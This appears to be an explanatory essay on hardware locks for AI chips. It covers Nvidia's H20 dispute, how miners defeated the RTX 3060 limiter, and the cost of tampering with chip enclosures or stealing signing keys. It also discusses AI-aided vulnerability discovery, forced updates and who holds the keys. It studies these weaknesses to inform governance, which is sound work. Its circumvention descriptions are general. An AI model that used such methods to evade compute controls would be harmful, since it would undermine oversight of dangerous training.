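China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology" (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). It published no evidence. Nvidia denied the charge. In an August statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.", the company argued that hackers and hostile governments would exploit any such feature, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

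CAIS Action Fund says the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". But the wording it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the act as requiring them. Still, a chip can report its location without having a way to shut itself down, so Nvidia's slogan is not a good argument against location checks.

The risk of driving away foreign customers is a better argument against licences. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 under which an advanced chip would need a valid licence before it could connect. Whoever issues the licences could disable a chip by refusing to renew one. A Chinese company would have good reason to fear that, and so might a French or Indian company that depended on a licence from Washington. If these customers bought chips from other countries instead, American officials would lose sight of them altogether.

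### A limiter on one kind of computation

Nvidia has itself restricted what customers could compute. In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, it released a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that ran games normally but detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and ran it at about half speed. Nvidia said it wanted to leave more cards for gamers, and it sold separate processors to miners.

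A few weeks later, Nvidia accidentally published a test version of its software that lifted the limit. That May, Nvidia brought improved limiters to more cards. By August, miners had software that recovered about 70% of full speed, and by May 2022 they could get full speed on most cards. In September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

Miners had a strong incentive to break the lock. If a card earned $5 a day at full speed, raising it from half speed to full was worth more than $900 a year, on a card with a list price of $329. Each miner also had the card at home and could use a method someone else had found.

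Ethereum mining was also easy to detect because it repeats one fixed calculation. AI developers keep changing how they train their models, and much of the arithmetic is the same as in scientific simulations. A limiter for AI training would therefore make more mistakes than Nvidia's did, and developers would have far more money at stake than miners. Nvidia's limiter did little harm to gamers and probably discouraged some miners for several months. Its record supports temporary restrictions on an activity that is easy to recognise, but not a permanent block on a broad one.

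### One film and a hundred thousand chips

The failures of copy protection may not carry over to AI chips, because the numbers are very different. If the world had 1,000 large AI data centres with 10,000 chips each, and owners managed to open one device in a million, they would open about ten chips.

| Devices | Number | Expected number opened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film players | 100 million | 100 | One is enough to copy a film for everyone |
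| AI data centres | 1,000 | 0.001 | Probably none |
| Chips in those data centres | 10 million | 10 | Far too few for a large training run |

The darknet argument depends on one successful copy supplying everyone, but one unlocked chip can't supply anyone with a large amount of computation. A run that takes 100,000 chips 100 days would take ten chips about 2,700 years. Inspectors can also visit 1,000 data centres but not 100 million homes.

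This comparison is fair for hobbyists and small criminal groups. It is much too favourable for a government or a large company that wants to cheat, because it would open all the chips in its own data centre. Suppose this costs $500 per chip once engineers have worked out a method. Opening 100,000 chips would then cost $50 million, less than 2% of the $3 billion needed to buy them at $30,000 each. Researchers extracted attestation keys from servers in 2025 with cheap equipment, so today's protections would not stop such an owner. FlexHEG enclosures would have to be far stronger. Ansari suggests the more realistic goal of seals that reveal tampering to inspectors, like those international nuclear inspectors use.

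A shared secret would remove the advantage even against a small group. If all 10 million chips accepted licences signed with one private key, anyone who stole that key could license every chip. Designers can give each chip its own key for signing reports, but somebody still has to hold the keys that certify chips and approve updates. Those keys would at least be in a few guarded buildings rather than in millions of homes, but they could still be stolen. In February 2022 hackers stole code-signing certificates from Nvidia, and criminals soon used them to sign malware.

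Extending the rules to home computers would bring back the film industry's problem. With 1.5 billion home computers, the same rate would leave about 1,500 open, which matters if one is enough to do harm. Suppose that each year, improved methods halve the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 98 in ten years, and a few years later a hobbyist could train it at home. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that flexHEGs could govern only the most advanced AI.

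A finished model can reach home computers much sooner, because it is a file. If somebody steals or publishes it, people can copy it as easily as a film. FlexHEGs could encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved chips, but they can't retrieve a copy that has already leaked. Chip controls may therefore delay a dangerous model and limit who can build the next one, but they may not keep an existing one out of circulation.

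### AI as a lock-breaker

All these calculations assume that few people can break strong security, but AI is making that skill more common. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

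AI has also made it easier to figure out how a program works without its source code. Volunteers used to spend years reconstructing the code of a single video game. In October 2026 the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of this work, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. Copy protection and anti-cheat software rely partly on code that outsiders find hard to read, so their makers will have to rely more on secrets in hardware or on checks by a server.

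Manufacturers can use the same tools to find flaws before attackers do. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). This helps devices that still get updates, but not an old phone that no longer gets them or a console with a flaw in code that nobody can change.

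FlexHEGs would be less exposed to attack than most locks. Petrie and colleagues want the software to be open source from the start, so attackers would learn no secrets by reading it, and they would still need a laboratory to get through the enclosure. Even if AI made successful attacks 100 times as common, chip owners would open 1,000 of the 10 million chips, and a run that takes 100,000 chips 100 days would take those 1,000 about 27 years. A remotely exploitable software flaw would be much worse, since it might affect every chip at once.

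### Updates that an owner can't refuse

FlexHEGs could enforce security updates more strictly than Secure Boot does. Microsoft has still not made Secure Boot refuse the bootloaders that BlackLotus exploited on all PCs. A guarantee processor could, for example, require an update every three months and block the AI chip if the owner doesn't install it. Supporters see this as a way to keep old flaws from lingering for years.

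Critics can point to CrowdStrike's faulty update. If a bad update stopped 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, their owner would lose $4.8 million a day. Operators could reduce the danger by trying each update on a few chips first, and three months is long enough for that. The requirement would also let whoever signs the updates stop every chip by withholding the next update. Petrie and colleagues designed their chip-destroying circuit so that nobody can trigger it remotely, but a chip waiting for an update is as useless as a destroyed one until the update arrives.

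### Rules that outgrow their purpose

Manufacturers used a law against copying films to fight makers of garage-door remotes and printer cartridges, and governments used Apple's app review to remove VPNs. Controls on AI chips could be put to similar uses. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the hardware behind these controls could help Nvidia enforce its ban on customers using its cheaper gaming chips in data centres, which might benefit Nvidia but would have little to do with safety. They also warn that governments could use badly designed controls for surveillance or to suppress lawful activities.

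Supporters reasonably value flexibility because nobody knows which rules AI will need in ten years. But a guarantee processor that can enforce a limit on training could later enforce a ban on encryption or on an opposition party's software. Petrie and colleagues mention a possible safeguard, a list of permitted uses that no later update could remove. This would protect existing uses better than a promise from the manufacturer, though its writers would have to predict which freedoms would matter.

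### Exemptions for states

Governments often exempt themselves from such rules. Section 1201, for example, doesn't apply to authorised work by American police and intelligence agencies. Armed forces would probably ask for the same treatment for their data centres. If a treaty exempted ten of the world's 1,000 data centres, their operators could train anything in them. In the earlier example, owners would be expected to open only 0.001 data centres. Ten is 10,000 times as many, so an exemption could matter far more than the strength of the enclosure.

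Petrie and colleagues hope that armed forces will sometimes want to prove things about their systems, for instance to reassure a rival that a model lacks a threatening ability. But a government with the most to gain from secrecy is the least likely to volunteer such proof. An agreement covering only civilian data centres could still prevent accidents at private companies, but it would do little about a military race.

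### Who would hold the keys

The flexHEG design does not specify who sets the rules. It could be the chip's owner, one government or a group of states that must agree. Suppose five states each hold a key, and an update needs signatures from three. No state could change the rules alone, and a thief would have to steal three keys. But if three states refused to sign, no update could go out, and after three months every chip would stop. Requiring four signatures would make abuse harder, but two states could then cause the same stoppage. The states could instead let chips keep running under the old rules during a dispute, but known flaws would remain unrepaired.

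Shared keys would address part of China's complaint about the H20, because no American official acting alone could shut down Chinese chips. China would still have to trust that the factory had built each chip to the published design, so Petrie and colleagues want every party to be able to monitor the supply chain. Agreeing on this would be much easier before a crisis than during one, and would require more cooperation on chips than the United States and China have yet shown.

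### Whose consent counts

Companies that run AI data centres are better placed to consent than people who buy phones, because they have lawyers and engineers, know what they are agreeing to, and can negotiate. Their choice is still limited when one supplier dominates. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. Nvidia's new requirement for Fleet Intelligence also applies only to companies outside the United States, whose governments had no vote on American export rules.

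Supporters reply that other people have not consented to the danger either. If a company trains a model that helps somebody start an epidemic, the victims will include people who never used it. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and chemical works without asking the owners for permission, and a data centre with 100,000 AI chips is more like those than like a laptop. This justification weakens as the rules reach smaller machines. A student with one graphics card poses almost no risk of training a dangerous model today, and she has no lawyer to negotiate for her. If falling costs made her card dangerous, overseeing it would mean putting a lock in nearly every home, and roughly 1,500 of those locks would already be open.
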